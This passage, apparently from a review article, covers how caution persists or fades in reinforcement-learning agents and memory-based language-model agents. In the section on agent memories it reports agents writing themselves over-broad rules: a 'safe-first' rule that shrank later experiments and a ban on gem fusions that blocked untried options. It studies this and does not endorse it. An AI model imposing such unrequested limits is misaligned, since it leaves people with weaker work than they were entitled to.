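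Separate memories prevent overwriting, but they can also preserve caution that is no longer needed. If a danger ended suddenly, a controller like SPIRE would probably start a new memory and leave the cautious one intact, and the caution would return whenever the controller's test movements gave the old result. If the danger faded slowly, the controller's predictions might never be wrong enough to trigger a switch, and it would update the cautious memory itself, much as gradual extinction is supposed to do. Jia and colleagues changed the tasks abruptly, so their experiment doesn't show whether a gradual change would have this effect.

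*Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) describes a system whose weights do not change after its initial training. From then on, it learns only by adding labelled examples to a store, which it consults when it makes a prediction. New examples cannot overwrite old ones, but an example that has become misleading also stays in the store until someone removes it.

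## Reinforcement-learning agents trained to fear

Most of the networks described so far learned from examples that researchers had chosen. A reinforcement-learning agent's own actions largely determine the examples it learns from, so if it stops going somewhere, it also stops learning about that place.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated road, and receives a number called the reward after each action. It learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Many methods do this by estimating Q, the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain situation, or state. After each action, the agent corrects its estimate:

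change in Q = learning rate × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − Q)

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule extended to include future rewards. The term in brackets is again a prediction error, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q and sometimes tries a random one. "Fear" in such an agent is just a number that lowers the value of certain states or actions.

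### A penalty for approaching a catastrophe

The first attempts to build fear into agents were meant to correct carelessness. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) worked with deep Q-networks, which estimate Q with a neural network trained on a store of past experiences. Once the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, it stops producing new examples of it, and the old ones drop out of the store. Further training then overwrites what it learned, and the agent repeats the catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember not to hit them.

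Their remedy is a second network, the fear model. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the last few states before it go into a danger store, and the earlier states go into a safe store. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each and learns to estimate F, the probability that a state will soon lead to catastrophe. The agent then moves Q toward a lower target:

target = reward + best Q in the next state − λ × F(next state)

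The published formula leaves out γ. Here λ sets the strength of the fear and is unrelated to the earlier λs. If λ is 40 and F is 0.1, the agent loses 4 points for entering the state.

The first test was a simple game in which a player earns more by standing higher on a hill but dies if it goes over the edge. An ordinary agent soon learned to stay back, but later began always walking uphill and kept falling off. All the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes more often, without a fear model, did not help.

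The warning also has to come early enough. In a game where the agent balances a pole on a cart, some fear models predicted danger only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. Lipton and colleagues therefore extended the danger zone to the 20 moves before a fall. They also tested three Atari games, where they counted each lost life as a catastrophe. Adding a fear model raised the score in all three, but in *Seaquest* the agents died about as often as before.

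The paper guarantees that fear lowers the average reward by at most λ × ε if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best strategy spends at most a share ε (epsilon) of its time in the danger zone. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, that limit is 0.005. But once a danger has gone, the best strategy may run through the old danger zone. If it spends half its time there, the limit rises to 0.25. With the λ of 40 from the hill game, it rises to 20, which guarantees nothing because the average reward can't fall by more than 1.

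Lipton and colleagues never removed a danger, so they did not test extinction. Their design would also make extinction difficult, because the danger store keeps its contents permanently. Suppose a state that makes up 2% of the danger store becomes safe, and the agent visits it until it also makes up 2% of the safe store. The fear model trains equally on both stores, so F for that state settles at 0.5. The agent would have to make all those visits despite the penalty.

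### Fear learned from someone else's examples

An agent with intrinsic fear must have some accidents before it learns to avoid them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this need by giving the agent examples, much as a parent warns a child. Their agent had to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal within 150 steps. Stepping into the road ended the episode but carried no penalty, so nothing told an ordinary agent that the road was bad.

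The researchers recorded 38 sequences of three moves toward the road and 38 of three moves in other directions, then trained a memory network to tell the two sets apart. As the agent walked, the network compared its last three views with the stored sequences, and the agent lost reward if those views looked enough like an approach to the road. The researchers tested different thresholds for this penalty, including 0.25, which a faint resemblance could meet, and 0.95, which required an almost exact match. An earlier version of the method compared single images instead of sequences.

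| Agent | Average steps per episode | Average reward from the task | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 | not given |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

The low and middle thresholds kept the agent out of the road somewhat longer, but the high one did not. None of the agents reached the goal regularly. An earlier method that could draw on an expert strategy averaged 0.769. Fear of single images made results worse because the penalty never quite went away. An agent that loses points at every step does best by ending the episode quickly, so it walked into the road.

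Sanchez and colleagues liken the low threshold to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people fear things that only loosely resemble a threat. The comparison is weak, since the middle threshold produced the longest episodes and there were only five runs of each kind. They did not test extinction. The road stayed deadly throughout, and the agent's own experience did not alter the 76 stored examples, so crossing an empty road safely would not have reduced the penalty.

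### The hot stove effect

A hypothetical delivery robot can take a shortcut through a loading bay or a longer route around it. Its learned values are 10 for the shortcut and 5 for the detour. Then a reversing truck hits it in the loading bay, for a reward of −100. With a learning rate of 0.5, the shortcut's value falls by 55, to −45. The robot now takes the detour every time, so the shortcut's value stays at −45 even if the trucks stop coming the next week.

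A learner that repeats what has worked will correct an estimate that is too high, because it keeps trying the option, but not one that is too low, because it stops trying. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Similarly, the dogs that kept jumping after Solomon's team turned off the shock didn't stay put long enough to learn that it was safe.

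Lipton and colleagues found that agents forget the dangers they avoid, which seems to be the opposite problem. The difference depends on how the agent stores its estimates. In a table with a separate entry for each state and action, an entry that the agent stops using does not change. In a neural network, states share weights, so the estimate can drift in either direction. Caution may then disappear while the danger remains, or persist after the danger has gone.

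A learner can come to underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner that tries an option whose payoffs average 0. It tries the option twice, then ten more times if the first two went well on average, but only once more if they went badly. If the first two averaged +1, the learner can expect a final average of 2/12, or about 0.17, because ten new results dilute the early luck. If they averaged −1, it can expect −2/3. When the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.14, and the final average is negative 59% of the time. Even among learners that apply Bayes' rule correctly, more than half end up with too low an estimate, although their estimates are right on average.

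Denrell cites good experimental support for the effect in individuals, but people do not always behave this way. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert report that the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk when payoffs kept changing. Perhaps people who know that payoffs change are more willing to retry an option that turned out badly.

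### Removing the penalty

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether avoidance fades after its cause is removed, which the two fear experiments did not test. In one simulated world, a corridor lined with lava led to a valuable goal, and an open path led to one worth 15% as much. Ordinary agents chose the valuable goal 73% of the time. Agents that were penalized whenever a threat was in view never chose it when the penalty was at its strongest setting. Prasad then removed the penalty and continued training, but the agents chose the valuable goal only 20% of the time. The figure was also 20% in a second world, where a shock had made agents avoid the short route. There were five runs, so a single agent that recovered could account for the 20%.

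Agents that had learned to seek a bonus, such as one for standing on a "drug" tile, stopped soon after Prasad removed the bonus. They had kept returning to the tile, so they learned that it no longer gave a bonus. The avoidant agents stayed away, so they had no chance to learn that anything had changed.

Prasad next tried a version of exposure therapy. Offering a reward at the feared place failed because the agents never went there to collect it, but penalising the safe route worked. The agents rediscovered the feared route as this penalty shrank to zero, and once it was gone they still chose that route 93% of the time in the first world and 90% in the second. Unlike most of Solomon's dogs after the sheet of glass was removed, the agents did not relapse. However, the final test was in the same world as the exposure, so it could not show whether their caution would return elsewhere.

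### Ways to make an agent try again

The simplest remedy for outdated beliefs is to give recent experience more weight, which the basic Q rule already does. At a learning rate of 0.5, three rewards of 10 would raise the shortcut's estimated value from −45 to about 3, but the robot has to use the shortcut to receive them. Denrell also proves that a learner that weights recent payoffs more heavily still underestimates an option on average if it samples that option less after bad results.

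An exploration bonus adds reward for trying something unfamiliar. If the bonus grows with the time since the last visit, the robot will eventually return to the loading bay. Such a bonus can be dangerous because some unfamiliar places are deadly. One of Prasad's comparison agents had a novelty bonus, and in a world with a strip of lava it reached the goal only 6% of the time, while an ordinary agent always did.

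Another approach is to detect change with a program that compares recent events with the agent's predictions and prompts the agent to relearn when they stop matching. This works well if the robot can tell from the detour that the trucks have gone, for example because the bay is quiet. If the robot senses no difference from the detour, its predictions still match and the program doesn't prompt it to relearn.

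Denrell and March note that learning more slowly or recalling less reliably also weakens the hot stove effect, but the learner then sticks longer with options that really are bad.

### Value decay

Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, turn unreliable recall into an algorithm. Alongside its normal learning, the agent repeatedly picks a state at random, whether or not it has been there lately, and moves the value of every action in that state toward a fixed baseline, b:

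new Q = (1 − η) × old Q + η × b

Here η is the forgetting rate. Normal learning keeps correcting the values of states the agent visits, so the decay mostly affects those of states it avoids. For a neural network, the same rule becomes an extra error term in training.

The agent goes back to the option it learned to fear only if the baseline b is higher than the value of the cautious alternative. The robot's detour is worth 5. If b is 0, the shortcut's value climbs from −45 toward 0, so the robot never switches. If b is 20 and η is 0.015, the shortcut's value overtakes the detour's after about 97 decays.

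Störck and colleagues also work out when an agent should forget an old value. If the old value is likely to be further from the truth than the baseline, the agent should forget it at once, and otherwise it should keep it. Since it is usually unclear which case applies, they choose a forgetting rate in between.

They tested the method on six tasks that changed during training, for example when a car's engine lost power or the correct landing pad switched. The table shows the average reward over ten runs. Higher is better, and figures can be compared only within a row.

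| Task | Original method | With periodic resets | Learning only from fresh experience | With value decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 98.9 | 213.8 | 475.5 | 394.3 |
| Driving up a hill | −187.3 | −187.3 | −147.8 | −177.3 |
| Inverted pendulum | 945.0 | 911.0 | 860.1 | 984.1 |
| Moon landing, four fixed actions | −280.6 | 1.8 | 24.1 | 14.3 |
| Moon landing, variable thrust | −25.7 | −4.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
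| Choosing a box | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

Value decay improved on the original method in all six tasks and had the best average rank. Its lead was not statistically significant, and a standard method that learns only from fresh experience beat it in four of the six tasks. Value decay also requires a way to generate realistic states at random, which is hard when the agent's input comes from a camera.

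Of the six tasks, the box task comes closest to a danger that has ended. The agent earns points for picking up one box and loses points for picking up the other, and the boxes occasionally swap roles without any visible sign. But each swap also makes the good box bad, so the agent starts losing points on its usual choice and has a reason to change, unlike the robot on its detour. None of the tasks tests whether value decay would bring an agent back to a place that has become safe while its cautious habit still works.

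### How long to wait before a retry

The cost of decaying caution can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose that after the accident the robot estimates the risk of the shortcut at 0.5, and that this estimate decays toward 0.05:

estimated risk after t steps = 0.05 + 0.45 × e^(−t/τ)

The time constant, τ (tau), sets the speed of the decay. A forgetting rate of 0.015 per step corresponds to a τ of about 67. The robot tries the shortcut again when the estimate drops below 0.1, which happens when e^(−t/τ) reaches 1/9, after about 2.2τ steps. If the danger is still there, the robot loses 100 points and the estimate goes back to 0.5. If the danger has gone, the robot has lost 1 point for every step it could have used the shortcut and didn't.

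| τ | Wait before each retry | Cost while the danger lasts | Cost if it ended just after the last accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 steps | about 4.5 per step | 22 in total |
| 100 | 220 steps | about 0.45 per step | 220 in total |

Neither value of τ is better in general. If the trucks keep coming for 1,000 steps after the first accident, a τ of 10 leads to 45 further accidents and a total penalty of about 4,500, while a τ of 100 leads to four and a total of about 500. If the trucks leave after 20 steps, the total penalty is about 2 with a τ of 10 and about 200 with a τ of 100. An engineer therefore needs some idea of how long such dangers usually last. The calculation also assumes that one safe trip proves the danger has gone, which is not true of rare hazards.

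### Harm that cannot be undone

The table's averages assume that the robot survives each accident and continues. If the danger is instead permanent and each retry has a one in ten chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving ten retries is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, even if it goes back to waiting after each one. It reaches its tenth retry after 220 steps with a τ of 10, and after 2,200 steps with a τ of 100. A larger τ delays the robot's destruction, but any finite τ eventually leads to it.

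A single retry may not be worthwhile either. At an estimated risk of 0.1, it is worthwhile only if 0.9 times the possible gain exceeds 0.1 times the possible loss, so the gain must be more than a ninth of the loss. That means about 11 steps of safe use if an accident carries a penalty of 100, but more than 111,000 if it would end a million steps of other useful work. If the accident could kill a warehouse worker, no number of saved steps would justify the retry.

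The estimate is also poor evidence because it fell with time, without anyone checking the loading bay. Value decay deliberately reintroduces the forgetting that intrinsic fear was designed to prevent, and Lipton and colleagues' pedestrian example applies to it directly. For irreversible harm, a designer could set the retry threshold below 0.05. The estimate never falls that low, so waiting alone would never lead to a retry. The robot would return only on other evidence, such as footage from a camera in the bay or a person's report.

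### Safe learning when conditions change

Most safe reinforcement learning methods assume that the environment stays the same and that engineers know the safety rules in advance, as *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Two other studies from 2026 measured what happens when conditions change.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues built three tests. In two, a running robot had to stay below a speed limit while it repeatedly lost and regained legs. In the third, a robotic arm had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a mug of coffee. The safety rule never changed and the agents knew when a new task began, but violations still often jumped at that point. One safe-learning method, constrained policy optimization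 (CPO), tipped the mug more often when it switched to the button task, both the first time and the second.

The researchers' method, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward and uses elastic weight consolidation to preserve what the agent learned earlier. The table compares it with CPO and an ordinary agent. Safety costs are comparable only within the same test.

| Method | Two-legged runner: reward | Two-legged runner: safety cost | Robotic arm: tasks completed | Robotic arm: safety cost |
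|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 2,079 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Safe EWC did well with the runner, but with the arm it avoided the mug largely because it failed at the task. The arm's safety costs varied enormously between runs. Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not solve the problem. They also never tested a case where a safety rule became unnecessary, in which elastic weight consolidation's protection of old lessons would be a drawback.

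In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) adjusts the safety rules themselves. A simulated car merges onto a motorway while the traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the quality of its sensors change. The system forecasts these conditions and sets the required gaps between cars to match. If the conditions are forecast to change faster than the car can adapt, the system tightens the limits further. It also keeps a budget of acceptable risk and spreads the remainder across the rest of the trip.

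Without safety rules, the car committed an average of 165.10 violations and earned a reward of 177.56. Fixed rules cut violations to 4.76 and the reward to 119.48. Adaptive rules cut violations further, to 1.55, and the reward to 109.70. Most of the gain in safety came from having any rules. The adaptive rules also made the car more cautious overall, so the experiment doesn't show that they let it recover lost reward when the road becomes safer. The system read the current conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to infer them from its sensors.

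## Cautious lessons in the memories of language-model agents

The reinforcement-learning agents stored their caution as numbers, while an agent built on a language model can store it as a written sentence, such as "ask before running the cleanup command", which is easy to read and to correct. But in two experiments from late 2026, agents followed their own lessons further than the evidence justified.

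Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave agents a series of machine-learning tasks with 30 minutes for each. Some agents kept their files and conversation from one task to the next, while identical agents started every task afresh. In one series, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 began by launching a large batch of test runs before saving an answer, and it ran out of time with nothing to submit. The agent correctly diagnosed the mistake and wrote itself a "safe-first" rule to save a valid answer within about three minutes, before any tuning, and to keep later experiments small.

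The rule prevented another missed deadline. But on the next task, the agent trained a modest model on part of the data and made only two valid attempts, while the agent that had started afresh made eight and combined 11 neural networks. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the cautious agent scored 0.978 and the fresh one 0.998. Over the two tasks that followed the failure, the cautious agent made 4 valid attempts and the fresh one 15. Qin and colleagues warn that memory alone may not explain the lost time, because other programs were competing for the same computer. The comparison was also a single pair of runs, though the agent's notes show it applying the rule.

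The other case comes from *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced 20 text games with hidden rules that agents had to discover by playing. In one of them, players combine ingredients into gems and then try to fuse them into more valuable ones. An agent fused jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its instructions for the fifth game then prohibited fusing any gems of the second or third tier. This ruled out combinations the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked.

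The agent's scores over the five games were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. The ban can't explain the whole plateau, which began two games before the ban appeared. But after a failed fusion, another agent running on different software also decided to "never combine tier-3 gems". It settled on a plan worth 426 points out of a possible 791. This is the hot stove effect again, since an agent that never tries a fusion can't find out which ones work.

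### Writing a lesson and finding it again

After a task, a language model typically reads the record of what the agent did and what happened, then writes a short lesson. The software stores the lesson in a file or database. When a new task begins, the software either gives the agent every lesson or searches for relevant ones. The search usually converts the task and each lesson into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The lessons whose embeddings are closest to the task's go into the model's context window.

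The wording of a lesson therefore affects how often an agent retrieves it. "Deleting files is dangerous" will match many more tasks than "Running the cleanup command without a backup wiped a customer's files," which will mostly match tasks about cleanup and backups.

Li and colleagues compared several ways of carrying experience from one game to the next. The table shows averages over three language models, as percentages of a reference score for each game. Improvement is the difference between the early and late games.

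| Method | What carries over | Best score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw histories | complete records of earlier games | 57.6 | 44.5 | 11.4 |
| Reflexion | short lessons from each game | 60.0 | 41.2 | 10.0 |
| ReasoningBank | reusable lessons from successes and failures | 57.3 | 39.3 | 6.7 |
| EvoTest | rewritten instructions and a small program | 58.7 | 43.7 | 6.2 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | routines from successful games only | 51.3 | 34.6 | 0.8 |
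| No memory | nothing | 52.3 | 33.0 | −1.6 |

Raw histories produced the most improvement on average, though Reflexion and ReasoningBank produced slightly more with Opus 5. A likely advantage of raw histories is that the agent can still see how little evidence it has. A complete record shows that one pair of gems failed, but an agent that reads only "never fuse gems" can't tell whether one pair was tried or fifty. Li and colleagues caution that their gem example does not prove that summarising caused the differences in the table.

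Agent Workflow Memory excludes failed games, so it produces no warnings from them, and it did little better than no memory. Other features of the method may explain this, but the result does not support discarding every lesson from failure.

### REALM: links that change after retrieval

Some designers have turned to memory science for better ways to update what an agent has stored. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents REALM, a system inspired by the finding that recalling a memory can make it changeable. Most systems update memory only when new information arrives, but REALM also updates it after each retrieval.

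REALM stores memories as a network of notes. A note can describe a person or thing, an event, a longer episode or a general fact. Each link between notes has a type, such as "triggers" or "contradicts", and a weight between 0 and 1. In the coding agent's memory, one note might record that a cleanup command wiped a customer's files, and another might hold the instruction to ask before running that command. Suppose the link between them has a weight of 0.5.

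When a question arrives, REALM first searches the text of the notes for starting points. A language model then judges whether these contain enough to answer the question. If not, REALM follows links to more notes and scores each one it reaches:

score = 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × link weight − time penalty

Similarity here means how closely the description of the link matches the question. REALM ranks what it has found and passes at most ten notes to the model that answers. Afterwards, a language model reviews the question, the answer and the retrieved notes. It judges which notes were useful and which were misleading, then decides whether to add, strengthen or weaken links between them. It also states its confidence in each decision, c, from 0 to 1:

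strengthened weight = w + c × (1 − w)

weakened weight = w − c × (w − minimum)

With a confidence of 0.8, strengthening raises a link's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, and weakening lowers it from 0.5 to 0.18 if the minimum is 0.1. For a link with a similarity of 0.7 and no time penalty, the score starts at 0.62 and becomes 0.78 after strengthening or 0.49 after weakening. A second weakening brings the weight to about 0.12, but the link never disappears because its weight can't go below 0.1.

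These formulas have the same form as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with the confidence as the learning rate and either 1 or the minimum as the target. But the target here depends on a language model's judgment of how useful a note was, not on whether harm followed. If the agent asks before every cleanup and nothing goes wrong, the reviewing model could easily judge the warning useful and strengthen its links, although nothing has tested whether the danger still exists.

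Song and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to test REALM on two sets of questions about long conversations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Best rival system | REALM without link updates | Complete REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 68.80 | 73.96 | 75.97 |
| LongMemEval | 63.80 | 62.98 | 65.11 |

Link updates added about two points on each test. On LoCoMo, most of REALM's lead came from its other parts. On LongMemEval, REALM scored slightly higher than the best rival, but would have scored slightly lower without the updates. Shuffling the LoCoMo questions barely changed the results, which suggests that the system had not merely adapted to one sequence.

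The LongMemEval gain is less convincing. That test has only one question per conversation history, so the network would have had no earlier retrievals to learn from. Song and colleagues therefore had language models write one to six practice questions for each history, from the sessions that contained the evidence for the real question. These questions directed the link updates toward the right part of the memory, which a real user's earlier questions might not do.

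REALM also leaves out the part of reconsolidation that matters most for an overcautious lesson, which is rewriting a memory when it is retrieved. Its review step can change the links between notes but not their text. A separate step can merge new information into an old note, but retrieval does not trigger it. If a note reads "never fuse gems", the review can make it harder to reach from other notes but can't correct it to "jade and opal do not fuse". The agent may still find the note after its links are weakened. On LoCoMo, 84.87% of the supporting evidence for correct answers came directly from the first text search, which ignores link weights.

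### A window for changing the note itself

*Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft design that comes closer to biological reconsolidation. Retrieving a note opens a 60-minute window in which new information can change its content. If the new information contradicts the note, the system blends the two. How much the note changes depends on confidence, how recent the information is and how serious the contradiction is. The 60-minute limit is only a software setting, since stored text doesn't become harder to edit with time.

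On LongMemEval, the system answered 75.8% of questions correctly with this mechanism and 76.8% without it. A simple search of the unprocessed conversations scored 78.4%. These differences are within the margin of error for 500 questions. The test was also poorly suited to the mechanism, because its conversations were designed to avoid contradictions and so contained almost nothing to correct. The result shows no measurable benefit, but the mechanism could still help where facts change.

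In the same experiments, removing near-duplicate notes did little harm, but merging groups of related notes into summaries cut accuracy to 48.4%. The summaries had lost details needed to answer the questions. A summary of a cautious lesson could likewise omit the condition that made the action dangerous.

The design also reinforces memories that contributed to a successful decision and preserves errors so that the agent can learn from them. Both rules could make caution last. The system would preserve the memory of the wiped files as an error, and might then credit the warning for every uneventful task, even when the warning made no difference. A patient can make the same mistake by crediting a tranquilliser for a calm trip to the supermarket.

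### Lessons that fade with time

Another way to remove a lesson is to let it fade. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a framework for selective forgetting, sorts forgetting methods into decay over time, deliberate deletion, removal of unsafe content, and adjustment according to use and feedback. In its basic decay formula, a memory fades exponentially from the last time it was reinforced.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, adopt a more flexible formula from earlier work, called a Weibull function:

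relevance = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the last successful retrieval, η (eta) sets how long decay takes, and κ (kappa) sets its shape. When κ is 1, decay is exponential. When κ is below 1, relevance falls quickly at first and then more slowly. With η at 30 days, a note unused for a week has a relevance of exp(−7/30), or 0.79, if κ is 1. If κ is 0.5, the formula uses the square root of 7/30 instead, giving a relevance of 0.62.

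| Days since last retrieval | κ = 1 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 90 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 180 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The curves for κ = 1 and κ = 0.5 cross at 30 days. In Lam and colleagues' proposal, the system deletes or archives a note when its relevance drops below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, an unused note lasts about 69 days if κ is 1 and 159 days if κ is 0.5.

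However, retrieving a memory restarts its decay. Suppose the coding agent has a cleanup task every week. Each time, it retrieves the warning and asks for permission, so the note is never more than seven days old by this measure. Its relevance never falls below 0.79 with κ at 1, or 0.62 with κ at 0.5. A lesson that the agent always obeys never fades, because the agent has to retrieve it to obey it. The warning will therefore last for years, even if a software update removed the danger the day after the accident.

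The same formula can remove warnings that are still correct. If a dangerous command comes up only twice a year, the agent will lose the warning before it next needs it, whatever value of κ the designer chose. This kind of decay depends on how often a subject comes up, which is weak evidence of whether the lesson is true.

Value decay in reinforcement learning does almost the opposite, weakening caution while the agent obeys it. A designer of written memory could get a similar effect by restarting a warning's decay clock only when something confirms the danger, such as another accident or a failed test. Obeying the warning would then no longer preserve it. But like value decay, this would be a poor rule for irreversible harm. Kerestecioglu and colleagues count time from when the system stored an event, with a half-life of about 29 days, but only for events that have not yet entered long-term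 memory.

### Keeping a lesson without using it

Deleting a note removes the lesson permanently, but if the deletion was a mistake, the agent may not relearn the lesson until the same harm happens again.

Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, propose keeping every observation and deciding separately which ones to use. Their system, RD-Forget, archives all its original observations. For each question, a language model builds a small temporary memory from them. It assigns every fact to a slot defined by a subject, a relation and a scope. If a newer fact fills the same slot, the system suppresses the older one for questions about the present.

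Suppose Mira used to work for Acme and now works for Beryl, which is in Lyon. When someone asks where Mira works, the system uses Beryl and suppresses Acme. It keeps the fact about Lyon because that answers a different question. If someone asks about Mira's previous job, Acme becomes available again.

This resembles extinction on Bouton's account, with the question serving as the context. It also shares extinction's weakness, since the model could misread a question as historical and bring back an outdated lesson. Unlike a rat, though, the system keeps a readable record of which lessons replaced which.

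Li and Li tested RD-Forget with four language models and found it more accurate than two rival methods in every comparison. To see which parts of RD-Forget mattered, they removed one at a time and tested the rest with GPT-5.6-Luna. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | Conversations | Updated facts | Facts in chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 91.86 | 93.59 | 74.00 |
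| No suppression of replaced facts | 68.60 | 60.26 | 51.00 |
| No access to suppressed entries | 88.37 | 91.03 | 65.00 |
| Memory built without seeing the question | 77.91 | 82.05 | 56.00 |

Suppression had the largest effect, so keeping old information available is harmful unless something controls its use. Being able to restore old entries helped less, but it helped on all three tests. Each test had between 78 and 100 questions, and the model that answered them also judged many of the answers.

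These questions all concerned facts, which are easier to replace than cautious lessons. "Mira works for Beryl" clearly replaces "Mira works for Acme". The warning about the cleanup command is replaced only if someone records that the command is now safe and the model assigns that record to the same slot. Asking permission for a hundred weeks without incident would not produce such a record.

### Damage from repeated rewriting

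Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that lessons often get worse when an agent revises them as it gains experience, so revision may not fix a lesson that is too broad.

The experiment began with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model was given the correct solutions and went through the puzzles one at a time, updating its written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated updates must have caused the drop.

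A larger test with 33 puzzles had the same outcome. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten rounds. Filling the context window with about 790,000 tokens (pieces of text) changed accuracy by less than four points, so the memory's length alone doesn't explain the drop.

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways lessons go wrong. The model combines experiences that don't belong together. It drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, so advice for one household task misleads it on a similar one. When its experience is narrow, it writes lessons that fit only the examples it has seen. The gem ban is an extreme case of a missing condition, because the lesson left out the names of the two gems that failed.

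To find out which part of the process did the most harm, they changed what each update could do:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, without rewriting | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records, without writing lessons | 76.6% |

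Deleting lessons helped, but rewriting them hurt. The model also wrote better lessons when it couldn't see its earlier ones, presumably because it couldn't build on their mistakes. The original records still worked better than any set of lessons.

Letting the agent manage its own memory did not solve the problem. Four recent models that could inspect, revise and delete their notes improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, rose to 80%, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so it still benefited overall.

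This is a serious problem for systems that can rewrite a memory whenever they retrieve it. A blended note becomes the starting point for the next blend, and the agent can no longer check it against what happened. REALM's review step avoids this problem by leaving the text unchanged, so it also can't correct a bad lesson.

### Revising and retiring a lesson

The simplest precaution is to keep the original record and attach each lesson to it. Li and colleagues suggest linking rules to the interactions behind them, so that an agent can return to the evidence when something unexpected happens. An agent that followed the link from the gem ban would find a single failed fusion. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping raw records by default and summarising only selectively. The records will eventually become too large to keep in full, so this only postpones the need for good summaries.

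Qin and colleagues also recommend recording with each lesson the conditions under which it arose and what should lead the agent to revise it. The safe-first rule could have read: "Save a basic answer first, then spend the remaining time on more ambitious models." That would have protected the agent from another empty submission without keeping its later experiments small.

An agent may ignore the conditions written into a lesson. In another of their experiments, agents received cards listing a claim, its evidence, its scope and the circumstances in which it might fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 21 cards about closely related forecasting tasks and concentrated on the type of model the cards favoured. Its forecasting error was 0.588, compared with 0.543 when the cards came from unrelated tasks and 0.538 with no memory. But an OpenAI agent with four related cards said it would not assume that their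 advice would transfer. It checked the new data, found a daily cycle of 288 readings where the cards had led it to expect 96, and adjusted its approach. Its first attempt had an error of 0.545, compared with 1.406 for an agent with unrelated cards. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that a lesson is most useful when the agent tests it.

Designers can also check lessons before storing them. Lam and colleagues propose the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework (SSGM), which separates the process that rewrites memory from the rules that govern it. Before a change enters long-term memory, the system checks it for consistency, accounts for its age and controls who has access to it. The framework is meant to stop three kinds of error from accumulating: false or malicious notes, facts that drift as the agent repeatedly summarises them, and conflicts that mislead the agent at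 retrieval. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the checks take time and that protecting memory from bad changes may also keep out good ones.

SSGM is a conceptual design. A consistency check alone would not have caught the gem ban, because the agent had tried only one fusion, which had failed, so nothing in its memory contradicted the ban. If the agent later noted that another fusion had worked, a system that favoured established memories might reject the new note because it contradicted the ban. The check would need to count both the cases that support a rule and the untested cases the rule forbids.

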